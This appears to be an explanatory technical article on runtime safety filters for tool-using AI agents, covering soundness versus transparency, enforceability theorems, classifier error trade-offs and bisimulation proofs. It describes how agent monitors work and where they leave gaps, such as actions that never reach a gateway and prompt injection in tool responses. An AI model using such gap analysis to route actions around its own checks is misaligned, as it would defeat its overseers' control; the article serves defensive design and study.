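# Testing whether a runtime safety filter leaves an AI agent's benign behaviour unchanged

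## What a runtime filter does and what "unchanged" means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, meaning software functions that read mail, edit files, move money or run commands. A runtime filter is a component outside the model that checks the agent's inputs, proposed actions or outputs while the agent runs, and can change what happens. Developers also call it a guardrail, gate, monitor or shield. People usually install one to stop harm, but they normally also expect legitimate work to come out as it would have without the filter. This second requirement needs its own evidence because a filter can meet either one perfectly while failing the other.

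Such filters are now common. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned one on by default for individual and team subscribers in its coding agent Claude Code, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. An automated check there handles most of the approvals that a person used to give by clicking.

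### Once round the agent loop

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, develops a theory of runtime filters around an assistant that handles email and payments. In a simplified version, the assistant has three tools: `read_inbox`, `send_email` and `transfer`. Its filter enforces two rules. Payments to any one recipient may not total more than 500 a day, and emails containing personal data may go only to addresses on an approved list. The user asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for 200 and email the supplier the receipt. The supplier's address is on the list, and the supplier has received no other money today.

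The user's request goes into the model's context, the text that the model reads at every step. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as `read_inbox()`. The model cannot run the call itself, so a host program runs it and adds the tool's response, here the text of the emails, to the context. The model reads the updated context and proposes `transfer(supplier, 200)`, and the host runs it and adds the bank's confirmation. After one more tool call for the receipt, the model writes a closing message to the user and the loop ends.

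Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building agents, lists four places on this circuit where a filter can sit: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The spending cap belongs at the tool call, the last point before money is spent. A check on the tool's response screens the emails before the model reads them, because a stranger's email can contain instructions aimed at the agent (prompt injection). Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing such policies, has eight points, including separate checks before and after each model call and at the agent's startup and shutdown.

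Where a filter sits determines which actions it can affect. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, counted 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. A simple gateway in front of the tool servers covers only one of them, though it reads the full content of the requests that pass through it. A check in the operating system's kernel could cover 13, but it gets only low-level facts such as file paths and can't link them to a particular tool call. When Toyoda and colleagues combined a gateway with the agent software's own permission check, eight of their 15 test actions still took effect without any policy check. Such gaps are bad for safety, and they also make a test of unchanged behaviour easier to pass. A filter can't change an action that never reaches it, so a benign task made mostly of such actions would pass with almost any filter.

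### What the filter can decide

Suppose the supplier had already received 350 that morning. Another 200 would take the day's total to 550, over the cap of 500. The filter can block the transfer, rewrite it to the 150 still allowed, or reroute it, say into a queue of payments for the next day. It can also hold the transfer and ask a person, which OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* implements as a pause. The software saves the run's state, someone approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes. If the supplier had received nothing that morning, the filter should allow the transfer.

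When a filter rewrites an action instead of blocking it, the new action complies with the policy but isn't always useful. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter whose policies are programs in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. When the filter blocks a call, a search looks for a small edit and a proof that the policy permits the edited call. On recorded denials, the search found such an edit for 88 of the 252 calls whose arguments were at fault. The paper's example cuts a spend of 70 to 40 to fit a budget, on the condition that the task allows a smaller amount. A task to pay an invoice for 200 would not meet that condition.

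Blocking a call rarely ends the run. The filters in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can return corrective feedback, and once the agent has used up its retries, they block the call permanently and alert a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system. The agent receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer path, and a person takes over after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Another check in the same system doesn't block anything, but it adds a warning to the context when a tool's response looks like an attack, which changes what the model reads next.

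### Why safety and unchanged behaviour come apart

In runtime-enforcement theory, a filter is sound if it lets no policy violation take effect, and transparent if it leaves policy-compliant behaviour unchanged, exactly or up to some stated equivalence. A filter that blocks every tool call is sound, because the office assistant can never break the cap or leak personal data, but it isn't transparent, because the assistant can't pay the invoice either. Allowing every call would leave the invoice task unchanged, but it would also let through a payment of 5,000 to a fraudster, so that filter is transparent without being sound.

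The block-everything filter also occurs in experiments. Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attack goals. A calibration method then set each judge's threshold to keep the average rate of missed violations under a chosen ceiling. At a ceiling of 5%, every judge blocked everything, probably because each calibration half contained only 17 or 18 attack goals, too few for a method of this kind to certify 5% at any milder setting. At a ceiling of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. A safety certificate is compatible with all of these outcomes, so it is no evidence that the filter lets ordinary work through.

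### What an observer can see

Comparing an agent with and without its filter requires a model of a system that acts. Process theory, the branch of computer science that studies interacting systems, uses the labelled transition system. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025) defines it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $Act$ and a relation $\rightarrow\ \subseteq S \times Act \times S$. If the triple $(s, \alpha, s')$ is in the relation, the system can go from state $s$ to state $s'$ by doing $\alpha$. For the office assistant, a state would include the mailbox's contents, the amounts paid today and the model's context. The action `transfer(supplier, 200)` takes the system from a state where the supplier has been paid 0 to one where it has been paid 200.

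A trace is the ordered record of the actions along one path, here `read_inbox`, `transfer`, `send_email`. Two states are trace equivalent if exactly the same traces start from them. (Traces do lose something, namely the stage at which a choice between actions falls. Bisimulation, a stricter comparison that goes state by state, keeps it, as *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) explains.)

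An outside observer cannot see the system's states. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) treats actions as the basic observables, from which the observer has to infer the rest. In *Unifying the Linear Time-Branching Time Spectrum of Process Semantics* (2013), the observer records each event as it happens. The verdict depends on which events the observer chooses to record. A filter adds a check before each tool call that it covers. If the observer records these checks, the filtered assistant trivially differs from the unfiltered one on every run. Ray's definition keeps only actions with an external effect, so a blocked call is not recorded. As Ray points out, the definition also ignores the delay, any retries, and whether the agent can tell that something blocked its call.

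Process theorists can choose from a range of equivalences, and the choice determines how much detail an observer can see. *When Are Prime Formulae Characteristic?* (2024) makes this point in general terms. The table below lists the practical options for agents, roughly from coarse to fine. Each observer sees what its row names plus everything in the rows above, so agreement at one row implies agreement at every row above it.

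| The observer sees | A difference in the invoice task that first shows here |
|---|---|
| Task result | The supplier never gets the money or the receipt |
| Final state of the environment | Payment and receipt arrive, but a half-written draft stays in the mailbox |
| Sequence of tool calls | The agent reads the inbox twice instead of once |
| Arguments of the calls | The agent searches the inbox for "invoice" instead of the supplier's name |
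| Text | The closing message to the user mentions a security check |
| Time of each event | The transfer goes out four seconds later |

Sankar and colleagues compared success rates (the top row). On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, agents succeeded 72.7% of the time without the filter and 70.9% with the version that explains its denials. These are averages across models. One model's success rate rose by 4.4 percentage points with the filter, and another's fell by 6.5. Success rates also can't show whether agents succeeded at the same tasks both times, or completed them in the same way.

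How far down the table a test should go depends on who relies on the result. A bookkeeper probably needs the ledger to match but can accept a second look at the inbox. A developer whose software parses the agent's tool calls needs the arguments to match too. Two observers of the same run can also reach opposite verdicts. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents a filter position in Claude Code that replaces text on the user's screen, for example to hide internal hostnames, while the stored transcript and the model's context keep the original. The user will see a change that someone comparing transcripts will not find.

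### Which runs count as benign

The requirement that behaviour stay unchanged should also cover only benign runs, since a filter should intervene in a theft. A run is benign if everything the agent proposes complies with the stated policy, so the same run can be benign under one policy and not under another. Microsoft's worked example for its specification is an email agent that must not write to external recipients. Under that rule, emailing the supplier a receipt is a violation, so the invoice task is not benign, although its user would see nothing wrong with it.

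Sankar and colleagues tested their filter on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents that also includes tasks labelled benign. Their policy let agents read customer records and public data but write nothing. The filter cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on the benign tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Benign success hardly changed in telecom (75.1% against 75.3%), where the tasks rarely need a write. By the benchmark's labels, the filter severely disrupted legitimate work in nearly every other domain. But the policy forbade most of the actions the filter stopped, so these were not false blocks, meaning interventions against compliant actions. Both readings are correct, because the filter faithfully enforced a policy that was poorly suited to the work. A test of transparency alone, which checks only whether compliant actions are left unchanged, would have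 missed the drop in benign success.

Turning a written policy into code creates a smaller gap of the same kind. Two rules in the τ²-bench filter are stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and the filter blocked 164 calls solely because of them. In Claude Code, users set part of the policy. Anthropic's filter trusts only the current code repository by default, but users can add their company's servers or storage. Editing a settings file can therefore change an upload from a violation to a benign action.

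Labels from a language model can also be wrong. Sankar and colleagues used a model to judge whether the calls that agents executed broke the written policy, then audited the 88 runs it flagged under the filter with feedback. Some of the flags didn't account for evidence that the filter had used, including 18 cases in which the filter had allowed an agent to switch on phone roaming because the customer's line was abroad.

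How to interpret an improvement also depends on the labels. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a filter that raised task success by blocking calls that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task unrecoverable. That is a change over all runs, but if every blocked call broke the policy, the benign runs may be unchanged.

Published rates of false blocks have these same difficulties, and they also use different units. Anthropic reports that its filter blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a test on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study, *Formal runtime verification for tool-using LLM agents* (2026), in which generic rules fired on 29.3% of benign runs. These figures are closer than they look, because the first is a share of actions and the second is a share of whole runs. If each benign action had an independent 0.4% chance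 of being blocked, about a third of 100-action runs would contain at least one false block ($1 - 0.996^{100} \approx 0.33$).

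## Which policies can be enforced without changing compliant behaviour

A short program can enforce a daily spending cap in a way that is both sound and transparent. No filter that decides before the money moves can do the same for a rule that every payment must eventually get a confirmation. Better engineering won't remove this difference, because it comes from the policies themselves. Theorists of runtime enforcement began to work out in 2000 which policies can be enforced this way on ordinary programs, and Ray revised that classification in 2026 for agents with tools.

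### From stopping a program to editing it

The simplest monitor, which Schneider analysed in 2000, receives a program's actions one at a time and either accepts each one or aborts the program. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, explain that such truncating monitors can enforce exactly the safety properties. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at some finite point, and no continuation can repair the damage. Write $P$ for the set of runs that satisfy the policy, and $\sigma' \preceq \sigma$ when $\sigma'$ is a prefix (a beginning) of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

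$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \text{finite } \sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall \tau \succeq \sigma' :\; \tau \notin P.$$

The spending cap fits this definition. Once the supplier has received 550 in a day, no later action can make that day compliant. A truncating monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and aborts the run at the transfer that would take the total above 500. It does not change runs that stay within the cap.

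Aborting the whole program is crude. In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which can also suppress single actions or insert new ones. Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, define an edit automaton by a set of actions $\Sigma$, a set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$ and a function

$$\delta : Q \times \Sigma \to Q \times \Sigma^*.$$

$\delta$ takes the current state and the program's next action, and returns a new state and the sequence of actions to run in place of that action. If the sequence is just the original action, the automaton has changed nothing, and if it is empty, the automaton has suppressed the action. In their example, an Android app must release the phone's media player before its screen closes. If the app calls `onStop` while it still holds the player, the automaton outputs `release; onStop`. If the app has already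 released the player, `onStop` goes through unchanged.

### Soundness and transparency as formulas

Let $F(\sigma)$ be the run that takes effect when the program proposes $\sigma$. The two requirements are then

$$\text{soundness:}\quad F(\sigma) \in P \;\text{ for every } \sigma,$$

$$\text{transparency:}\quad \sigma \in P \;\Rightarrow\; F(\sigma) \cong \sigma.$$

The symbol $\cong$ stands for an equivalence between runs that someone has to choose. Under strong transparency it is equality, so the filter must leave the trace of a compliant run identical. Weak transparency allows any equivalent trace. For instance, if the equivalence ignores extra reads, a filter may open the inbox itself to check an address and still count as transparent. An equivalence that relates every run to every other would make even a filter that blocks everything transparent, so a claim of weak transparency means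 little without a stated equivalence.

*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) uses two small monitors to show why both formulas are necessary. The policy forbids a server from accepting a new request before it has answered the previous one. One monitor suppresses every request, while the other suppresses only requests that arrive while an earlier one is unanswered. Both keep violations out of a faulty server's visible behaviour, but only the second leaves a correct server's behaviour unchanged.

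Bielova and Massacci pointed out that neither formula limits how much a filter may alter a run that breaks the policy. Suppose the assistant proposes a transfer over the cap and then a harmless email. One filter blocks the transfer and allows the email, and another blocks everything until midnight. The user would notice the difference, but both filters can be sound and strongly transparent, because transparency applies only to runs that comply from start to finish.

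Combining filters can also cause errors. Riganelli and colleagues describe a second Android rule, which requires an app to stop a playing media player before its screen closes. The monitors for the two rules work correctly alone, but if an app breaks both rules at once, the first monitor may release the player before the second tries to stop it, and the stop call fails with an error.

### When actions cannot be undone

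Edit automata get much of their extra enforcement power from being able to delay actions. For example, the policy that every `pay` must have a later `confirm` isn't a safety property, because an unconfirmed payment could still be confirmed, so no finite trace proves a violation. But an edit automaton can enforce it by holding each `pay` in a buffer and releasing it when `confirm` arrives. The finished trace is `pay, confirm`, exactly as proposed, so the automaton is strongly transparent.

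Khoury and Hallé report the general result of Ligatti and colleagues. Monitors with unlimited power to delay can enforce the infinite renewal properties, where

$$\sigma \in P \;\Leftrightarrow\; \forall\, \text{finite } \sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \exists\, \text{finite } \tau \preceq \sigma :\; \sigma' \preceq \tau \,\wedge\, \tau \in P$$

for every infinite run $\sigma$. A compliant run, in other words, keeps returning to points at which everything so far is in order, and at each such point the monitor can release what it has held back.

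This works only if the program can carry on as though the held action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues noted that email breaks this assumption, because a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide that it never sent the message. The office assistant would have the same problem with payments if its confirmation had to quote the bank's reference number. The assistant couldn't continue until the bank responded, and the filter wouldn't release the payment until the assistant continued. Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both, or only observe them. They class sending an email as suppressible but not insertable.

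Ray's model for agents builds the irreversibility in. A gate is a function that takes the history of external effects so far, the proposed action, and the scores of any judges (classifiers that assess whether an action breaks the policy). It returns allow, block, or substitute another action, and it must decide before the action runs. Transparency is now prefixwise. If $a_1 a_2 \cdots$ is the proposed sequence of external actions and $c_{\le t}$ is what has taken effect after $t$ proposals, the gate must satisfy

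$$a_1 a_2 \cdots \in P \;\Rightarrow\; c_{\le t} = a_1 \cdots a_t \;\text{ for every } t.$$

The payment buffer fails this condition. Its final trace is right, but for a while the agent has proposed a payment that hasn't happened.

Ray adds a graded measure, utility loss, which is the probability that the gate alters an action given that the action is compliant:

$$U(g) = \Pr[\,g \text{ alters } a_t \mid a_t \text{ is compliant}\,].$$

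Unlike transparency, utility loss also counts compliant actions in runs that contain a violation elsewhere. The filter that blocks everything until midnight can be perfectly transparent and still have a large utility loss. This makes utility loss more informative for agents that sometimes violate the policy during legitimate work.

### The enforceability theorem

A history is good if some continuation of it complies with the policy. Ray proves that, for a policy that permits at least one run, a gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate can recognise the policy's good histories.

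The proof of one direction constructs a gate that tracks the history and blocks exactly those actions that would turn a good history into a bad one. The history therefore never becomes bad, so the gate is sound. A compliant run passes only through good histories, so the gate blocks none of its actions.

For the other direction, suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden run $x$ whose every prefix also begins some compliant run. If the gate receives $x$ one action at a time, the history and proposed action at each step form a prefix of $x$, so some compliant run begins with them. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action in that compliant run, and the gate has the same inputs in both runs, so it must also allow the action in $x$. The gate therefore allows all of $x$, which contradicts soundness.

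The proof needs to define soundness as the complete run satisfying the policy, and the theorem then holds. Ray instead defines soundness as the absence of a bad finite prefix, which is adequate for safety properties. But no run has a bad prefix under the payment rule, including $x$, so by that definition a gate that allows everything would be sound for the payment rule.

Under that reading, a gate can't enforce the payment rule both soundly and transparently. Because the run `pay, confirm` is compliant, a transparent gate must allow `pay` immediately. If the agent then stops, the payment has been made without a confirmation, so the gate is unsound. Blocking `pay` would prevent this, but it would also change the compliant run. Replacing `pay` with a different action breaks transparency too, and replacing it with an equivalent payment brings back the original problem. Ray also shows that letting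 the gate decide at random doesn't remove this limit.

Adding a deadline makes the rule enforceable. Suppose that one of the three actions after each payment must be a confirmation. Three other actions in a row would then violate the rule irreparably, so if the first two are not confirmations, the gate can refuse any third action except `confirm`. The new rule is weaker than the original because an agent that stops early can leave a payment unconfirmed without violating it.

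Many ordinary rules for agents are safety properties. Enforcing a daily cap per recipient takes one counter for each recipient and day, and enforcing "send nothing after the user revokes access" takes one bit of memory. A filter can enforce these rules and leave compliant behaviour exactly unchanged, as long as it gets correct facts about each action.

### Policies that compare several runs

Some policies constrain how runs relate to each other. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, use a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one possible world a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the same slot is a confidential job interview, and it offers 11 o'clock. Both offers are harmless taken alone. Together they reveal that the hidden reason influenced the answer.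 The policy requires, for any two runs $t$ and $t'$,

$$\text{low}(t) = \text{low}(t') \,\wedge\, D(\text{hi}(t)) = D(\text{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\text{obs}(t')).$$

Here "low" covers the request and other open inputs, and "hi" is the sensitive context. The function $D$ extracts the part of the sensitive context that the task may use, in this case the free and busy times. The function $\alpha$ keeps the part of the assistant's disclosure that matters to the policy.

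Any single run satisfies this formula, since a run always agrees with itself. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a filter that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of the policy. A single-run filter that catches a violation must therefore also reject a run that was compliant on its own. A sound filter could block every disclosure once the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, but then the assistant could hardly propose a meeting.

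Their experiment with nine language models as judges illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because the judges lacked the information they needed to detect the leak. When shown one step at a time, eight judges never blocked the leaking runs in 30 trials each. The ninth blocked them in three trials and also blocked one harmless control. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the leak every time and one flagged it in 17 of 30 trials. As for how often agents leak in this way, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not do so in 80 trials, which puts its rate below about 3.7% for that task.

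Some failures that build up over several steps fall outside this class. In 22 of 60 runs in another of their tests, an agent shared more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to. A filter that added up the disclosures prevented all of these failures and blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs. The theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, because a running total is a property of a single run.

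### Running the program more than once

Developers can also prevent such leaks without detecting them. Devriese and Piessens introduced secure multi-execution, which runs the program once for each security level, with only the inputs that this level may see. Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, write it as

$$\text{ME}[p](x) = \bigcup_{\ell} \; p(x{\downarrow}\ell)\,@\,\ell,$$

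where $x{\downarrow}\ell$ is the input with everything above level $\ell$ removed, and $@\,\ell$ keeps only the output addressed to level $\ell$. For the scheduling assistant, one run would receive only the free and busy times, and colleagues would get its answer. Another would receive the whole calendar, and only the user would see what it produced. The answer to colleagues can't depend on the interview because the run that wrote it had no access to the interview.

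The method is also transparent, in the sense that $\text{ME}[p](x) = p(x)$ for secure programs. If the public output never depended on the secrets, removing them changes nothing. (The program must also still finish when it runs without them.)

The drawback is that the program has to run many times. With data from Alice, Bob and Charlie, and outputs that may go to any combination of them, it has to run eight times, once for each subset, and for $n$ people it has to run $2^n$ times. Algehed and Flanagan prove that no scheme can avoid this growth if it treats the program as a black box, meaning that it can only run the program on chosen inputs and read the outputs.

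Their proof supposes that some scheme needs only polynomially many runs. With enough people, the scheme must then leave some group $S'$ untried, so it never runs the program on data from exactly that group. Consider three programs:

- `empty` never outputs anything.
- `greater` sends the group a mark whenever everyone in the group has supplied data.
- `equal` sends the mark only if nobody outside the group has supplied data.

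The programs `empty` and `greater` are secure, but `equal` leaks, because the group can learn from the mark whether outsiders took part. When everyone supplies data, the scheme can't distinguish `equal` from `empty`, so it must output nothing. When only the group supplies data, the scheme can't distinguish `equal` from `greater`, so transparency requires it to output the mark. What the group sees then still depends on other people's data, so the scheme doesn't stop the leak.

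The bound is for the worst case, and coarser security levels make the number of runs manageable. *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (Algehed and Flanagan, 2021) describes an alternative that gives each person their own level and merges all combinations of people into a single top level. For $n$ people, this needs at most $n + 2$ runs. Ten people need at most 12 runs instead of 1,024, which matters a great deal when each run is a long session with a language model. However, the coarser scheme can't send a result to Alice and Bob while keeping it from Charlie.

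These theorems cover programs that take all their input at the start and always give the same output for it. A language-model agent keeps receiving input as it runs. Its output may also vary by chance between runs, so for agents the equation $\text{ME}[p](x) = p(x)$ would have to become a statement about distributions of outputs. The theorems rule out an efficient, general solution for ordinary programs, and the problem is unlikely to be easier for agents that act and sample as they go.

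### When a fallible classifier judges the policy

The enforceability theorem assumes that the filter has correct facts about each action. A counter can supply the amount already paid, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement, and a classifier that does so will make mistakes. The filter then cannot guarantee exact transparency and also catch every violation, so there is a trade-off between false blocks and misses (violations it lets through).

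Suppose a classifier rates emails low, medium or high. Of the compliant emails, 80% score low, 15% medium and 5% high. Of the violating ones, 10% score low, 30% medium and 60% high. These invented figures give the following options:

| What the filter blocks | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% |
| High scores | 5% | 40% |
| High scores, and half of the medium ones at random | 12.5% | 25% |
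| High and medium scores | 20% | 10% |
| Everything | 100% | 0% |

Compliant emails can get any score, so a filter with no false blocks has to allow everything. Some violations also score low, so a filter with no misses has to block everything. Between these extremes, the best rule first blocks the scores that are most common among violations relative to compliant emails. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that no other rule based on the same information misses fewer violations at the same rate of false blocks. Combining or wrapping the same scores differently can't improve this trade-off either, but more information about each email sometimes can.

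A developer should therefore set a target for both errors together. Ray's example is at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks. The classifier in the table is far from meeting this target, because to get down to 5% misses, the filter would also have to block half of the low scores, which would raise false blocks to 60%.

Adding classifiers doesn't necessarily help. If the filter blocks any action that at least one of three classifiers flags, and each classifier wrongly flags 2% of compliant actions, the filter will wrongly block between 2% and 6% of them, depending on how much the classifiers' errors overlap. The frontier also describes only a single decision, but in Ray's live runs a block changed what the agent proposed next.

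### Transparent to the check, but not to the policy

Every filter allows whatever passes its own check, so it is transparent to that check by construction. But users care about the intended policy, which may differ from the check. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, separate the check from the policy. A filter is sound if the policy allows every action that passes the check. Transparency to the policy requires the converse, that every action the policy allows passes the check, so a proof of soundness does not establish it.

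In one paper's example, an agent helps a woman named Oma renew her passport. The policy lets the agent mark her application as ready if no recorded event has invalidated the earlier checks. Oma then edits the form, but the edit isn't recorded. The policy still allows the agent to mark the application as ready, but the filter also checks that the current draft is the one that passed, so it blocks the action. Formally this is a false block, though most people would think the block was right. A mismatch between the check and the policy shows that one of them is wrong, and someone has to look at the case to find out which.

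Missing information can also force a mismatch. Alglave and Cousot prove that a filter can accept exactly the acceptable actions only if no two situations that look the same to it require different decisions. Suppose the spending cap also covers payments that the user makes by phone, but the filter counts only the assistant's transfers. A day on which the user has already paid the supplier 350 then looks the same as a day without payments. To be sound, the filter must refuse the invoice for 200 on both days, which is a false block on the day without payments. It also can't give "over the cap" as its reason, because that would be false on that day. Access to the bank statement would solve the problem, but further analysis of the assistant's log would not, because the log doesn't include the phone payments.

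A test of transparency therefore needs labels that don't come from the filter. If testers call a run benign whenever it passes the filter's own check, the false-block rate is zero whatever the filter does. The 164 calls that Sankar and colleagues' filter blocked only because of its stricter rules would all count as correct blocks in such a test.

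## Proving equivalence step by step with bisimulation

A proof that a filter leaves benign behaviour unchanged has to cover every benign run, including runs no tester thought of. Bisimulation makes this manageable by checking single steps instead of comparing whole runs. If two systems start in matching states, and every step from a matching pair can lead to another matching pair, then their behaviour matches however long they run.

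### The definition and the game

Take a labelled transition system with states $S$ and actions $Act$. A relation $R \subseteq S \times S$ is a bisimulation if, for every pair $(p, q) \in R$ and every action $\alpha$,

$$p \xrightarrow{\alpha} p' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists q' :\; q \xrightarrow{\alpha} q' \,\wedge\, (p', q') \in R,$$

$$q \xrightarrow{\alpha} q' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists p' :\; p \xrightarrow{\alpha} p' \,\wedge\, (p', q') \in R.$$

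Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains the pair. We can compare the office assistant with and without its filter by putting both versions into one transition system and checking whether their starting states are bisimilar.

The same idea can be described as a game between two players. The attacker picks one of the two systems and makes a move in it, and the defender must answer with the same action in the other system. The attacker then moves again and may switch systems. The defender loses if it cannot answer, and wins if the attacker runs out of moves or the game goes on for ever. Two states are bisimilar exactly when the defender can always win from them. A bisimulation $R$ gives the defender a winning strategy, which is to answer each move so that the new pair of states is also in $R$.

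### Why equal sets of traces are not enough

Imagine a badly designed filter. When the assistant reads the inbox, the filter silently settles at random whether email or payment will stay available for the rest of the session. Write $a$ for `read_inbox`, $b$ for `send_email` and $c$ for `transfer`, and suppose for simplicity that the assistant does only one thing after reading. With a dot for "then" and a plus for a choice, the two systems are

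$$\text{unfiltered: } a.(b + c) \qquad\qquad \text{filtered: } a.b + a.c$$

Both systems have the same traces, namely the empty one, $a$, $ab$ and $ac$. A tester who compared many recorded runs of each system would find every trace in both. But in some sessions, a user with an invoice to pay would find that the assistant can't pay it.

The attacker wins this game in two moves, first playing $a$ in the filtered system to reach the state where only email is left. The defender has to answer with $a$ in the unfiltered system, which leads to the state where both options are open. The attacker then switches to the unfiltered system and plays $c$, which the defender cannot match in the filtered system.

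The attacker must be able to switch between the two systems. If the attacker could move only in the filtered system, the defender could always match the move, because the unfiltered assistant can do anything the filtered one can. Process theorists call this one-way matching a simulation. A filter that blocks everything would pass this test, so proving that behaviour is unchanged requires matching in both directions.

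The transparency formulas from enforcement theory would also catch this filter, because they compare what takes effect with what the agent proposed in the same run. Pooling traces from different runs loses that link. Equal traces can fail to imply bisimilarity only where the same action from the same state can lead to different states. Checking bisimilarity therefore matters most for filters that make random choices or rely on facts that the trace doesn't record.

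### Which filter effects each variant ignores

The definition above is strong bisimulation, in which every step counts. Almost any filter fails it, because the filtered assistant performs checks that the unfiltered one doesn't. Process theorists therefore write $\tau$ for an internal step that the observer can't see, and $q \Rightarrow q'$ if $q$ can reach $q'$ by zero or more such steps. In a weak bisimulation, the defender may add internal steps before and after the matching action:

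$$p \xrightarrow{\alpha} p' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists q' :\; q \Rightarrow \xrightarrow{\alpha} \Rightarrow q' \,\wedge\, (p', q') \in R \qquad (\alpha \neq \tau),$$

and the same with the roles of $p$ and $q$ exchanged. If the attacker makes an internal step, the defender may answer with any number of internal steps, or stand still.

| Variant | What has to match | A filter effect that it ignores |
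|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every step, internal ones included | None that appears as a step in the model |
| Weak | Visible actions, and the options open after them | An extra check before each call |
| Branching | As for weak, plus the options open at each point on the way | An extra check that leaves all options open |
| Stutter | Changes in chosen facts about the state, such as the ledger | Extra steps that leave those facts alone, even a second look at the inbox |
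| Probabilistic | Also the probability of each step | Random choices that affect only the filter's own memory |

Weak and branching bisimulation can give different results for the same filter. Suppose an assistant reads the inbox ($a$) and can then send an email ($b$), but a timer may silently ($\tau$) remove that option and leave only payment ($c$). This behaviour is written $a.(b + \tau.c)$. Adding a filter that sometimes removes the email option at the moment of reading gives $a.(b + \tau.c) + a.c$. Weak bisimulation treats the two as equal because the original assistant can also end up with only payment, by reading the inbox and letting the timer run out. Branching bisimulation distinguishes them because the original assistant always passes through a state in which it can still send the email.

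Weak bisimulation can also miss endless retries. If the filter retries its check whenever its server fails, the model allows it to retry forever. Weak bisimulation ignores this possibility as long as the check could still succeed at every point. Stricter versions count endless internal activity as a difference. None of the variants in the table measures how long a step takes.

For agents driven by language models, the omission of probabilities is more serious. If the assistant emails the receipt in 99% of runs without the filter and in 50% with it, both outcomes are still possible in both systems, so the first four variants can treat them as equal. In a probabilistic bisimulation, $R$ is an equivalence relation, and for every pair $(p, q) \in R$, every action $\alpha$ and every class $C$ of related states,

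$$\sum_{s' \in C} P(p, \alpha, s') \;=\; \sum_{s' \in C} P(q, \alpha, s'),$$

where $P(p, \alpha, s')$ is the probability of going from $p$ to $s'$ by $\alpha$. This is a demanding standard. A filter that wrongly blocks one action in a million fails it, though it would leave almost every short run alone.

### A proof that holds for any model

For a filter that really does leave benign runs alone, the proof is short. Let the state $s$ of the unfiltered assistant contain everything that the model or the tools can read: the context, the mailbox, the ledger, and any call that the model has proposed and the host has yet to run. The filtered assistant's state is a pair $(s, f)$, where $f$ is the filter's private memory, such as the amount already paid to each recipient today. Assume that on every benign history the filter

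1. finishes its check and passes the action on unaltered,
2. returns the tool's response unaltered, and
3. writes only to $f$, which neither the agent nor the tools can read.

Now pair each state of the unfiltered assistant with the same state plus any filter memory that can accompany it:

$$R = \{\, (s, (s, f)) \;:\; \text{some benign history leads to } (s, f) \,\}.$$

This relation is a weak bisimulation. The starting states are in it, so only three kinds of step remain to be checked.

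*The model writes something*, either text or a proposed call. The model has the same context in both systems, so it can write the same things in each. Both assistants move to the same new $s'$, and $f$ does not change.

*The filter checks a proposed call.* This internal step takes $(s, f)$ to $(s, f')$. Since $s$ does not change, the unfiltered assistant takes no step and the pair remains in $R$.

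*The host runs a call*, such as `transfer(supplier, 200)`. If the unfiltered assistant moves first, the filtered one completes its check and then runs the same call. If the filtered assistant moves first, the unfiltered one has the same call waiting and runs it. Both ledgers were the same before the call, so the bank can return the same responses. Each context receives the same text, and the new states match again.

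In the invoice task, the filter's record for the supplier goes from 0 to 200 during the last of these steps. The relation allows any reachable $f$ because a filter may store different notes for the same $s$. For example, it may or may not have saved the list of approved addresses from an earlier check. Such differences don't matter as long as they never affect a benign action.

The proof must also handle the case where the agent proposes a violation, since the filter will then intervene and the states will stop matching. The simplest solution is to end the comparison at that point in both systems. For an agent that sometimes breaks the policy, the theorem then covers each run up to the first proposed violation.

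No step in this argument depends on how the model chooses its words. The argument needs only that the same context gives the same distribution over outputs, and that the filter leaves the context alone. The model can be weak, badly trained or newly updated, because both systems contain the same one. For the same reason the argument extends to probabilities. Summed over the filter's possible memories, the chance of each visible step is the same with the filter as without it:

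$$\sum_{f'} P\big((s, f) \Rightarrow \xrightarrow{\alpha} (s', f')\big) \;=\; P(s, \alpha, s').$$

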